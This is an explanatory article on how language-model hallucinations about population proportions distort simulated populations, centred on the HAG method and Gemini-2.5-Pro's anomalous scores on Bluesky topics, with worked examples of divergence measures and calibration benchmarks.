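# How false background knowledge in a language model distorts simulated populations

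## What is a world knowledge model, and what does it mean for one to hallucinate about a population?

A world knowledge model is a language model that a researcher asks for background facts. (A language model is a program, such as GPT or Gemini, that learns from a huge body of text to answer requests in ordinary language.) In social simulation, these facts are about people. The researcher names a topic, such as an online discussion of climate policy, and asks which kinds of people take part and in what proportions. Software then creates simulated people to match the answer. *HAG* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this sense for one component of a method that builds populations to suit a topic. If the model's answer is false, the simulated population will have the wrong mix of people, even if each person in it looks ordinary.

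### Simulating people with language models

In agent-based simulation, which predates language models, a modeller creates many simplified individuals, called agents, gives each one a rule of behaviour, and observes what they do as a group. Newer simulations replace the rule with a language model. The researcher writes a persona, which is a list of attributes such as age, education and country, and instructs the model to act as the person it describes. In an example from *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026), the model acts as a 26-year-old graduate student in a big city and chooses which factor matters most in a job: salary, stability, personal interest or work-life balance. As Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *MetaPersona*, repeating this over many personas turns one model into a simulated population, whose pooled answers can stand in for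 a poll.

Some simulations collect only individual replies, while others let the agents read and answer one another so that researchers can study how the group behaves. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) uses this distinction to sort the field. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) lists studies in which researchers tested alternative newsfeed algorithms on simulated social media users or examined how recommendations produce echo chambers.

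Simulated populations also have commercial uses. Dina (2026) reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that the start-up Simile had reached a valuation of $2 billion, and that the American pharmacy company CVS Health had used 400,000 of Simile's simulated consumers to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Political campaigns are an emerging market, and Karpas (2026) discusses focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) offer simulated users for testing products in *MatrAIx*, with tasks such as finding out how many shoppers would still buy a six-pack of soda after a $2 price rise.

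The answer to the soda question depends on how each simulated shopper responds and on how many shoppers of each kind there are. Suppose 80% of young shoppers would still buy, and 20% of old ones. A crowd with equal numbers of each gives 50%, while one that is three-quarters young gives 65%, even though every agent behaves as before. So somebody must decide who is in the crowd before the simulation starts. Ye and colleagues argue that this decision limits how accurate the simulation can be, because careful prompting later cannot repair a population that misrepresents its target.

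Simulated respondents can give wrong answers even when the simulated population is correct. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Such errors are in the agents' behaviour, whereas this section concerns errors made earlier, in the model's picture of the population.

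### Three places to get the proportions

Census and survey records are the obvious place to begin. Ye and colleagues draw individual rows from the American Community Survey, where each row is one anonymous respondent, so each set of attributes belongs to a real person. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, are more pessimistic about census data because most of it comes as separate totals for age, sex, income and so on. Combining these totals can produce a persona who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance. This problem concerns summary tables, not the individual records that Ye and colleagues use. Li, Chen and colleagues add that census data often leave out lifestyle and beliefs, which matter a lot for opinions.

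The difficulty in simulating a population is now matching it to the group being studied, rather than making it large enough. *S²-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million personas based on real survey data, which was processed and statistically calibrated into household records of 36 fields. But a census describes the residents of one country, while the people who discuss game development on a particular social network are a small and unusual selection from many countries.

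Personas built from the posts of people who actually discussed a topic come closer to that selection. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) built more than 160,000 personas from a large collection of blogs. The raw set reflected the peculiarities of people who use such platforms, so they resampled it until its answers to a personality questionnaire matched those of about a million real people. This method requires a known target distribution, which they note is rarely available for a specific group. Chen and colleagues also object that persona pools drawn from user data cannot adapt to a topic that is missing from the logs.

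The remaining source is what a language model has absorbed from its training text. Using it costs little, takes minutes, and produces an answer for any topic, including those no census covers, such as the colonisation of Mars, one of the test topics in *HAG*. A researcher can ask for the proportions one attribute at a time, as Chen and colleagues do, or request a whole distribution in a single call, as Özkan (2026) does in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*.

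When Özkan tried the single-call method on a past national election, it came very close to the official result. Özkan attributes this to recall, since the result was well known before the model's training ended. The third source is easiest to trust where the training text contained the answer, but in those cases the researcher could usually have looked it up. The model is attractive for topics that no survey covers, where it has to work by analogy from related topics. It may do this well, but the lack of data makes its answers hard to check.

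### Marginal, conditional and joint distributions

"The proportions" can mean several things. Here is an invented discussion with 100 participants, divided by age and education:

| | Under 35 | 35 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| No degree | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| All | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A marginal distribution gives the shares of one attribute alone, such as the 60% of participants who have a degree and the 40% who do not. These shares appear in the margins of a table like this one. A conditional distribution gives the shares within a group. Among the under-35s, 30 of 40 (75%) have a degree, compared with 50% of the older participants. The joint distribution gives the share of every combination of attributes, shown in the four inner cells. For example, under-35s with a degree make up 30% of all participants.

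*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) treats these as a hierarchy in which each step requires more detailed knowledge. The joint distribution contains the other two and can be calculated from them. For example, if 40% of participants are under 35 and 75% of those have a degree, then 30% of all participants are under 35 and have a degree (0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30). The demographic tree in *HAG* uses this multiplication. Each branch carries a conditional share, and multiplying the shares along a path from root to leaf gives the share of one complete persona.

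Someone can know a population's marginals exactly and still be wrong about how its attributes combine. Knowing only that 40% of people are under 35 and 60% have a degree, they might treat the two as unrelated and expect 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% to be young graduates, when the true share is 30%. For this reason, Li and colleagues argue in *MatrAIx* that a collection meant to represent a population needs more than plausible individual profiles. It must also preserve the marginals and the dependencies between attributes.

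### What counts as a hallucination

Plečko and colleagues distinguish factual knowledge, which answers questions with one right answer, such as the capital of England, from probabilistic knowledge. An example of the second kind is the sex of computer science graduates in the United States, where the right answer is a proportion because some graduates are male and others are not. Their benchmark, on which models did poorly overall, also asks whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. A model that always answers "no" may be giving the most likely answer each time, but it still gets the distribution wrong.

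A world knowledge model needs to know both what a topic is and what proportion of the people involved have a given trait. Suppose beekeepers use a hashtag. If the model mistakes it for the supporters' tag of a football club nicknamed the Bees, it has made a factual error about the topic, and every proportion it then supplies will describe football supporters. If it instead recognizes the tag as the beekeepers' but puts 70% of them over sixty when the real figure is 35%, only the proportion is wrong.

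A false statement of this sort is usually called a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces instead of admitting uncertainty, much as a student guesses in an exam. A request for shares that add up to 100% encourages this kind of guessing because its format has no place for "I don't know".

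*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition, under which an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a stated reference world and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. The reference might be a document, a database or the official list of Nobel laureates. The definition extends easily to proportions. "Probably true" is too vague for it to cover, but evidence can contradict "70% likely to be true", and a demographic tree consists of claims like that.

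A hallucination about a fact is a statement that the model presents as known but the reference contradicts. A hallucination about a population is a share, or set of shares, that the model presents as known but that differs from the reference distribution by more than the reference's uncertainty can explain. The definition allows for uncertainty because a stated percentage is almost never exactly right. For example, a random sample of 50 people estimates a share near one half only to within about 14 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, so a model's estimate that differs from the sample's by ten points is not clearly false.

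Liu and colleagues allow a claim to be true, false or unknown. If nobody has counted the participants in a topic, a claim about what share of them belongs to a given group is unknown, so it can't yet be called a hallucination even if it is badly wrong. Liu and colleagues also reserve the word for errors in the model's picture of the world, which excludes bad output with other causes. For example, a model that could state the right shares if asked, but writes the most typical persona every time it has to invent someone, produces a skewed population without hallucinating.

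### How far apart are two populations?

Measuring how far shares are from a reference requires a measure of distance. Three are common in this literature, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose the real participants fall into three age groups, youngest first, with shares P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the generated population has shares Q = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The generated population has nobody in the oldest group, and the missing 0.2 has moved to the middle group.

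Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0|) = 0.20

TVD runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest error in the share of any subgroup formed from the categories. Here no age group, and no combination of age groups, is off by more than 20 percentage points. Özkan reports a second forecast of the election mentioned above, in which simulated voters chose one by one. It gave the largest party 88.0% when its true share was 42.6%. The TVD was 0.454, which is that party's 45.4-point error. Too many of the simulated voters had chosen the same party. TVD would have been the same if a model had stated those wrong shares directly, so it measures the size of an error but not its cause.

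Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares shares by their ratio and depends on which distribution comes first. KL from Q to P multiplies each share in Q by the logarithm of its ratio to the share in P, and adds up the results. The first group contributes nothing because its shares agree, and the third contributes nothing because its share in Q is zero:

KL(Q‖P) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.3) ≈ 0.37 bits

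In the other direction, from P to Q, the third group contributes 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0), which is infinite, so one empty category makes the whole score infinite. Programs usually avoid this by putting a tiny share into each empty category, but the score then depends partly on the size of that share.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) removes both awkward features. It takes the average of the two distributions, M = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), computes KL from P to M and from Q to M, and averages those:

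JSD = ½ × (0.075 + 0.161) ≈ 0.12 bits

The result is the same whichever population comes first, and it cannot exceed 1 when measured in bits. Some software reports the square root instead, which would be 0.34 here, so two published figures are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

All three measures ignore the order of the categories, so they penalize mistaking people in their twenties for people in their thirties as much as mistaking them for pensioners. For attributes like age, Özkan therefore adds the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the misplaced people are from their correct categories.

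Chen and colleagues report JSD and KL, with the generated population as the first argument of KL. This makes the KL score limited when the generated population leaves out a real group (0.37 bits in the example), but it can be enormous when that population contains people where the reference has none. They also compute each score on one attribute at a time and average over the attributes. This way, the careless combination of age and education described earlier would score a perfect zero because both of its marginals are right, although 12 of its 100 people are in the wrong cell of the table.

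## What went wrong when Gemini-2.5-Pro built populations for Bluesky topics?

One published case ties a skewed population to false background knowledge in the model that planned it. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues presented HAG (Hierarchical Agent Generation) in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They used four language models to build populations for the same topics. On topics from the social network Bluesky, three of the models gave similar results, but Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did far worse on one measure. Chen and colleagues attributed this to hallucination, which may well be right, but they give little evidence for it.

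### How HAG builds a population

HAG starts from a topic and a target number of people. The world knowledge model draws up a demographic tree for the topic, and software then finds or invents people to fit it.

The model first chooses up to five attributes from a list of twelve that Chen and colleagues provide: gender, age, education, country, language, marital status, occupation, financial status, social class, income level, religion and ethnicity. It ranks its choices by their influence on what people think and do about the topic, and this ranking sets the levels of the tree from the top down. For AcademicSky, a Bluesky feed for academic discussion, the ranking was education, occupation, country, language, age. An attribute that the model leaves out has no level. The AcademicSky tree has no level for gender, so it doesn't control how many of the simulated academics are women.

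The model then estimates what share of the people involved in the topic has each value of the top attribute. Within each of those groups, it estimates the shares for the next attribute, and so on to the bottom. Each time, it is asked for a "plausible probability distribution" over one to five values, with probabilities that sum to exactly 1. Chen and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, to 0. At that setting the model always picks the most likely word, so repeating a question would usually produce the same answer, even if it was wrong.

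If t is the topic and v₁ to v₅ are the values along one path, the share of the population at the end of that path is

W = w(v₁ | t) × w(v₂ | v₁, t) × … × w(v₅ | v₁, …, v₄, t)

where each w is a share that the model supplied and the upright bar means "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the people on AcademicSky have a doctorate, 50% of those are university lecturers, 40% of those live in the United States, 90% of those speak English at home and 30% of those are in their thirties. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.0324, so a population of 1,000 has room for 32 people of exactly this description.

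A full tree with five levels and five branches at every fork takes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 requests for a distribution and produces 3,125 different personas. The tree is smaller when the model generates fewer than five values at a fork, which the prompt allows.

The software first tries to fill the 32 places from the World Values Survey, an international survey that records respondents' age, education, religion and so on. If at least 32 respondents fit the attributes on the path, the software samples 32 of them. If only 20 fit, it takes all 20 and the language model invents the other 12 to match the same attributes. For the four Bluesky topics where Chen and colleagues report the split, the survey supplied 65% to 69% of the people.

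The survey, which Chen and colleagues describe as a safeguard against "hallucinated statistics", ensures that most of the simulated people have a combination of attributes found in a real person. But the language model still sets the quotas, and a wrong quota can be filled with real respondents as easily as a correct one.

The survey also limits how detailed a tree can be. Chen and colleagues compared trees of three, six and nine levels. With three levels, the survey could fill 79% of the population, but alignment with the reference was the worst of the three (the error is 0.875 in the paper's text and 1.575 in its table). With nine levels, few respondents matched all the attributes on a path, so coverage fell to 25% and the model had to invent most of the people. Six levels gave the lowest alignment error, 0.504, compared with 0.582 for nine. The choice of attributes mattered more. A tree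 with the same five attributes for every topic (age, gender, country, education and income) had an error of 1.205, compared with 0.573 when the model picked attributes to suit the topic.

### How Chen and colleagues scored the populations

The test topics came from three public collections of posts and reviews: eleven topics from Bluesky, two Amazon product categories (baby products and musical instruments) and two films from IMDB (*Forrest Gump* and *Joker*). For each topic, Chen and colleagues built a reference distribution from the people who had posted about it.

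They then gave each generated population five scores. JSD and KL measure its distance from the reference, one attribute at a time. The diversity error compares how varied the two populations are, using the Gini-Simpson index. For each attribute, this index is the chance that two people drawn at random differ on that attribute, calculated as 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. The error is the absolute difference between the two populations' indexes, averaged over the attributes.

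The other two scores do not use the reference. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigns both on a scale from 1 to 5. For individual consistency, it rates one persona at a time on whether the attributes fit together and suit the topic. For archetypal relevance, software first groups similar personas into clusters, and GPT-4o then rates whether the typical members of the main clusters are plausible core participants.

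Chen and colleagues compared HAG with four simpler methods. Random Select draws World Values Survey respondents at random. Topic-Retrieval picks the respondents whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the topic, which it measures by converting the texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. Neither uses a world knowledge model. LLM Generate has the language model write personas directly from the topic and a template. HAG-Flat prompts the model to estimate how each attribute is distributed given only the topic, then combines the attributes as if they were unrelated.

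On Bluesky, HAG reduced the three alignment scores (JSD, KL and diversity error) by an average of 37.7% across all four models compared with direct generation. Recalculating the average without Gemini gives about 35.5%, so the anomaly makes little difference to the overall result. HAG also beat HAG-Flat on average, but these scores are a poor test of what the tree adds because none of them measures how two attributes combine. The only direct evidence on combinations is a heat map of education and income for scientific research topics. HAG's population clusters along the same diagonal as the reference, with higher incomes at higher levels of education, while HAG-Flat's population forms a grid.

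### The scores that stood out

These are the results for HAG on the Bluesky topics. Lower is better in the first three columns and higher in the last two.

| Model | JSD | KL | Diversity error | Archetypal relevance | Individual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.354 | 1.084 | 0.281 | 3.750 | 3.510 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.320 | 0.619 | 0.250 | 4.000 | 3.712 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.313 | 0.873 | 0.260 | 4.000 | 3.690 |
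| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.393 | 4.052 | 0.259 | 3.500 | 3.558 |

Gemini has the highest KL, nearly four times GPT-4's and more than six times GPT-oss-120b's. Its JSD is also the highest, but only 11% above GPT-4's. Its diversity error and individual consistency are similar to the other models', and its archetypal relevance is the lowest by a quarter of a point.

Random Select, which ignores the topic, had a KL of 2.489 and a JSD of 0.628. Compared with this random draw from the survey, Gemini's populations were worse on KL but much better on JSD.

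The two measures can disagree this much because KL, with the generated population first, depends heavily on the direction of the error. The two hypothetical errors below are the same size, but in the top row the model adds a group that the reference lacks, and in the bottom row it leaves out one that the reference has.

| Error | Reference | Generated | TVD | JSD (bits) | KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
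| Adds a group | 50%, 50%, 0% | 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 3.3 or 5.9 |
| Omits a group | 40%, 40%, 20% | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

The top row has two KL values because the score depends on the placeholder share used for the empty category. A share of one in a million gives 3.3 bits, and one in ten billion gives 5.9. Chen and colleagues don't state their placeholder or the base of their logarithm, so nobody can convert 4.052 into a number of misplaced people.

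The pattern still suggests that Gemini's trees put a noticeable minority of people into categories that were empty, or almost empty, in the reference. Omitting real groups would not have raised KL this far, and neither would putting everyone into a common category. If half the reference population and everyone in the generated population belong to a category, KL is only 1 bit.

An error of this kind can leave the other scores unchanged. Suppose 80% of the people in the reference are American and 20% are Canadian, while the generated population is 80% German and 20% Austrian. Every country share is wrong, but both populations have a Gini-Simpson index of 0.32, so the diversity error is zero. The individual consistency score would not reveal the error either, because a German engineer with a German engineer's education and income is believable.

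This matters for topics that have no reference. Chen and colleagues tried HAG on one such topic, the colonization of Mars, and could report only the population's diversity and the average of the two judge scores. On the Bluesky topics, that average was 3.53 for Gemini, 3.63 for GPT-4 and about 3.85 for the other two models. Gemini was only 0.1 below GPT-4, a gap that would hardly have alerted anyone to a problem.

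### Was it hallucination?

Chen and colleagues say little about the cause. In their results, they attribute the anomaly, after inspection, to "world knowledge hallucinations regarding specific topics". In their limitations, they cite it as an example of how HAG depends on its model's knowledge. They do not name the topics, quote any false shares or explain what the inspection involved. They may have found something absurd in Gemini's trees, or they may have inferred the cause from the scores.

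Their other results offer some support. This table gives the KL for each model under the three methods that use one.

| Model | Bluesky: LLM Generate | Bluesky: HAG-Flat | Bluesky: HAG | IMDB: LLM Generate | IMDB: HAG-Flat | IMDB: HAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.432 | 1.497 | 1.084 | 1.176 | 0.914 | 0.734 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.967 | 2.518 | 0.619 | 0.884 | 0.473 | 0.421 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.035 | 1.063 | 0.873 | 1.093 | 4.950 | 3.135 |
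| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 6.513 | 4.665 | 4.052 | 1.010 | 7.231 | 1.034 |

On Bluesky, Gemini had the highest KL under all three methods. The tree can't be the cause, since direct generation has no tree and did even worse. On the Amazon topics, every model scored between 0.69 and 1.19 under every method, and Gemini was unremarkable. The problem therefore appeared only with this model on the Bluesky topics, as one would expect if Gemini had false beliefs about some of them.

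The archetypal relevance scores support the same conclusion, and they do not depend on the reference. When the models wrote personas directly for Bluesky topics, GPT-4o gave Gemini's typical participants an average relevance score of 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for each of the other three models. A low score means that the main groups look out of place for the topic. That is more consistent with Gemini misunderstanding what a topic was than with it identifying the right groups but getting their proportions wrong.

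The relevance scores probably rest on very few ratings, though. Every Bluesky relevance score is a multiple of 0.25, which suggests that Chen and colleagues scored four topics rather than all eleven, because GPT-4o gives whole-number marks and eleven whole numbers cannot average 3.25 or 3.75. If so, the difference between 2.5 and 3.25 is three marks in total, and one bad topic could account for the whole anomaly. The other three models had an average KL of 0.86 with HAG. If Gemini matched that on three topics and scored 13.6 on the fourth, its average would be 4.05.

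Chen and colleagues also report the survey's coverage for four topics: BlackSky, Game Dev, AcademicSky and GreenSky. If these were the same four, their names might have caused the confusion. BlackSky is a feed for Black users and GreenSky one for environmental issues, but BlackSky is also an American satellite-imaging company and GreenSky an American lender. A model that confused either feed with the company of the same name would describe entirely different people. This is a guess, and Chen and colleagues list a written description beside each name, which should have prevented the mix-up if they included it in the prompts.

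The main reason for doubt is that high KL values also appear where hallucination is an unlikely or impossible explanation. Topic-Retrieval scored 5.725 on Bluesky, worse than Gemini with HAG, and it uses no world knowledge model that could hallucinate. On IMDB, HAG-Flat scored 7.231 with Gemini and 4.950 with DeepSeek-V3.2, and Chen and colleagues do not comment on either result. Both models surely know *Forrest Gump*, though they might have false ideas about who reviews it. But Gemini's KL for the same two films drops to 1.034 when it builds a full tree, which would be odd if a settled false belief were the cause. The method of asking can evidently produce a spike by itself, and so can more ordinary faults, such as category labels that do not match the reference's.

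Gemini's Bluesky problem persisted across all three methods, unlike the IMDB spikes. Hallucination is a reasonable explanation, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it, and Chen and colleagues published little else.

### A reference inferred from posts

We can call a share false only if we know the real one, and nobody had surveyed the people who wrote these posts. *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (Failla and Rossetti, 2024) describes the collection that Chen and colleagues drew on. It contains some 235 million posts by more than 4 million accounts, and includes the output of eleven feeds. A Bluesky feed is a stream of posts selected by a user-made program, often on one theme. HAG's eleven Bluesky topics are these eleven feeds, which are also in *Bluesky Social Dataset* (2025), the release that Chen and colleagues cite.

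The collection does not record anyone's age, education or income. Failla and Rossetti left out even the profile texts and pictures to protect privacy. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o infer a persona from each user's posts, and used these personas as the reference.

To check this step, Chen and colleagues had ten doctoral students in sociology review samples, and the students agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time. They also took texts in which users had stated something about themselves, such as their religion or income, and removed the statement. GPT-4o then answered "Unknown" in 94.3% of cases instead of making something up. Three runs on the same texts gave consistent personas 95.8% of the time.

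The masking test is the most informative of these because it addresses the worry that GPT-4o fills gaps with stereotypes. The repeated runs show only that GPT-4o's inferences are stable. The students' agreement shows that informed readers found the inferences reasonable, but not that they were true, because neither the students nor GPT-4o could check them against the users' own answers.

The masking test also conflicts with the prompt that Chen and colleagues print. In that prompt they tell GPT-4o to choose only from a list of allowed values and to pick "the most common/general option" when the posts do not reveal an attribute. They also tell it to keep in mind that members of the community "may have specific characteristics". Perhaps "Unknown" was on the list, or they used a different version of the prompt in the test.

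If the printed instruction did apply, it would distort KL especially. People whose posts don't reveal an attribute would all be put in its most common category, and rarer categories would be empty. Suppose that 6% of a feed's users are over 65 but none of them mentions their age, so the reference has nobody over 65. A model that estimates 10% would be closer to the truth than one that estimates zero (four points off instead of six), but it would get a worse KL score. KL compares its 10% with the reference's zero, which adds about 1.7 bits for that attribute when one in a million is used in place of zero.

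The remark about the community's characteristics raises a different problem because it invites GPT-4o to use its own beliefs about who uses a feed. The test therefore partly compares one model's beliefs with another's. Two of the three models that did well, GPT-4 and GPT-oss-120b, come from the same company as GPT-4o and might share its assumptions. But DeepSeek-V3.2 comes from a different company and did about as well, so shared assumptions can't fully explain the results.

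Even perfect personas would describe the people who post in a feed, who may differ from the people a model describes when asked about the topic. The clearest example is the News feed, where all posts come from verified news organizations, 75 by Failla and Rossetti's count. These organizations have no age or religion. BlackSky shows everything posted, on any subject, by users who have identified as Black and asked to join. Quelle and Bovet (2024), in *Bluesky*, note that professional scientists curate the Science feed, so the people who post there may differ greatly from the wider public that discusses science online.

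Some of the feeds are also tiny. Science has 1,716 authors, but What's History has 71 and Political Science has 46, which is below the minimum of 50 that Chen and colleagues set for a topic. With so few people, categories can be empty by chance. If 3% of the people who discuss political science on Bluesky belong to some group, a random sample of 46 would miss that group about a quarter of the time, and a model that correctly included it would then score worse on KL.

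The posts also stop on March 18, 2024, six weeks after Bluesky began admitting people without an invitation. A model that learned about Bluesky from later text might describe its later users accurately and still disagree with the reference.

All four models were compared with the same reference, and three came much closer to it, so these weaknesses alone don't explain Gemini's result. But because of them, Gemini's shares could have been less wrong than its KL of 4.052 suggests.

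### Repeating the test

Chen and colleagues measured the populations but did not have the simulated people answer a poll or talk to one another, so the effect of Gemini's errors on a simulation's results is unknown. For future work, they propose connecting the world knowledge model to a search system so it can look up documents about a topic before giving shares. They also recommend auditing the generated agents before any critical use.

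Later research has not filled the gap. Ye and colleagues discuss HAG as a method that adapts a population to its topic, but they ran their own experiments with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 and sampled the demographics from real survey records, so they did not test Gemini's beliefs about Bluesky.

Repeating the original test has also become difficult. When Chen and colleagues first posted their paper in January 2026, any developer could send requests to Gemini-2.5-Pro. In September, Google (2026) restricted the 2.5 models to developers who had used them before. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Google has redirected requests for Gemini-2.5-Pro since December 1, 2026 to a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which does not accept a temperature setting. Anyone who sends HAG's requests to Google under the old model name will therefore get answers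 based on a different model's background knowledge.

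## How much do language models know about who makes up a population?

Nobody could check the population shares Gemini-2.5-Pro gave for Bluesky, because nobody had surveyed its users. Other researchers avoid this problem by asking models about populations that governments and companies have measured. The better models beat blind guessing in these tests, but their estimates were often far off and their stated confidence was much too high.

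### Tests against American surveys

Plečko and colleagues built their benchmark from ten American datasets, including the American Community Survey, a national survey of drug use and the FBI's arrest statistics. Of its 169 tasks, 75 concern the distribution of one attribute within groups defined by another, such as marijuana use by age. The other 94 concern a yes-or-no outcome in groups defined by two to five attributes.

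They put the questions in two ways. One is to ask about an individual ("Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?") and take the probabilities that the model attaches to "yes" and "no" as its estimate of the shares. The other is to ask for the probability itself, which the model picks from 22 options between 0% and 100%. These are the best average scores, out of 100, among models that anyone can download:

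| | Groups defined by one attribute | Groups defined by two to five |
|---|---|---|
| Question about an individual | 22 | 17 |
| Question about the probability | 41 | 33 |

Asking for the probability nearly doubled the scores, so these models had information about proportions that did not show up in their answers about individuals. Asking for a probability is also closer to what a world knowledge model has to do. The models in the table are fairly small and date from 2023 to early 2025. Plečko and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models from April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on 63 of the 94 harder tasks. These did better than the others but still poorly.

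Each task's score is based on the gap between the model's shares and the real ones in each group, averaged across groups and weighted by their size. A score of 100 means that the error is no larger than the survey's own sampling error, and a score of 0 means that the model did no better than a guess made without any knowledge. That guess gives every answer the same probability or, for a yes-or-no outcome, uses 0% or 100% for everyone if that is closer to the truth.

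The choice of guess has a large effect. Suppose that 5% of younger people and 20% of older people have some condition, that the two groups are equally large, and that a model's estimates are 10% and 25%. The model is five points too high in both groups, but its score depends on which guess earns zero:

| Guess that earns zero | Average error of the guess | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 37.5 points | 87 |
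| 0% for everyone | 12.5 points | 60 |
| The true overall average, 12.5%, for everyone | 7.5 points | 33 |

Plečko and colleagues would use the middle row here. They also tried the guess in the bottom row, which knows the overall average but nothing about how groups differ. On the 63 tasks it scored 46, and they note that counting it as zero would bring every model's score close to zero. (The 41 and 33 above come from other sets of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the 46.)

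One could object that the benchmark's verdict depends on the baseline. Judged against the top row, the same models would look fairly knowledgeable. The bottom row is arguably too strict, because it uses the true overall average, which a model may well not know for an obscure topic. Still, whichever baseline one prefers, giving every group the correct overall rate on those 46 tasks was about as accurate as using a model's separate estimate for each group, or more accurate. HAG's demographic tree relies on such separate estimates at every level below the first.

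The models did best on arrests by sex and race, census questions, the sex of graduates by degree, and the sex and race of workers by occupation. The agencies behind the arrest, degree and occupation figures publish those tables on their websites. Plečko and colleagues found no signs that the models had memorized the answers, though their test was indirect. Several of these questions are about who makes up a group, so the results are somewhat encouraging for social simulation. They may not carry over to groups for which nobody publishes such a table, like the people who discuss game development on Bluesky.

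### Estimates and margins of error

A wrong share does less harm if the model signals that it is unsure. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, tested whether eleven models do this on 400 population statistics, 100 each from personality questionnaires from many countries, an American health survey, international health statistics and job advertisements. One question was what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. They chose figures that can be calculated from the raw data but are unlikely to appear word for word in any publication.

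For each question, each model gave an estimate and a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned before answering.

Two of the eleven, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, do no such reasoning and served as controls. Here are the other nine, most of which came out between August and December 2025. The error is a percentage of the true value, so a 20% error on a true share of 50% is ten percentage points.

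| Model | Median error, low reasoning | Median error, high reasoning | No usable answer, low | No usable answer, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | 21% | 22% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 24% | 2% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 6% | 24% | 89% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 37% | 17% | 13% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 64% | 34% | 22% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89% | 78% | 23% | 14% |
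| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 82% | 12% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 91% | 25% | 25% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the amount of reasoning. GPT-5.2 improved with more reasoning, but the models overall did not improve consistently. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner seem to get worse, probably because at low effort they left many questions unanswered and the ones they answered were easier.

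On the American health questions, the models' estimates were much too low for common conditions and habits. Their median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues also compared the models with a flat guess of 50%. The models beat it 97.5% of the time when the true figure was below 20%, but only 57.8% of the time when it was above 50%. Part of that drop occurs because a guess of 50% is much closer to a true figure of 55% than to one of 5%. This does not explain the gap between the medians of 18.0% and 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues suggest that models default to low figures when they are uncertain about health.

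They corrected the margins of error with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that requires some questions with known answers. They set aside 30% of the data for this and divided the model's error on each question by the width of its stated range. They then found the value, q, that about 95% of the results did not exceed, and replaced every range in the remaining data with the model's estimate plus or minus q times the stated width. The new ranges contained the truth close to 95% of the time for most combinations of model and subject.

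Typical values of q were between 2 and 5, which Hobor and colleagues describe as expanding the ranges two to five times, but their formula makes the repaired ranges four to ten times as wide because it applies the adjustment on both sides of the estimate. If a model's estimate is 18% with a range of 15% to 21%, and q is 4, the new range runs from zero to 42%. The wider range reflects the uncertainty better, but the estimate is still 18%, and a simulation that takes its quota from the estimate will be just as wrong as before. The method also needs at least 15 known answers of the same kind for each model and subject, so it can't be used on a topic that nobody has surveyed.

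*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on 178 statistics about jobs, company finance and health, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. On average, a model's estimate was about as good as one based on five records chosen at random from the real data. If half of a population has some trait, an estimate of that share from a random sample of five people will be off by 19 percentage points on average.

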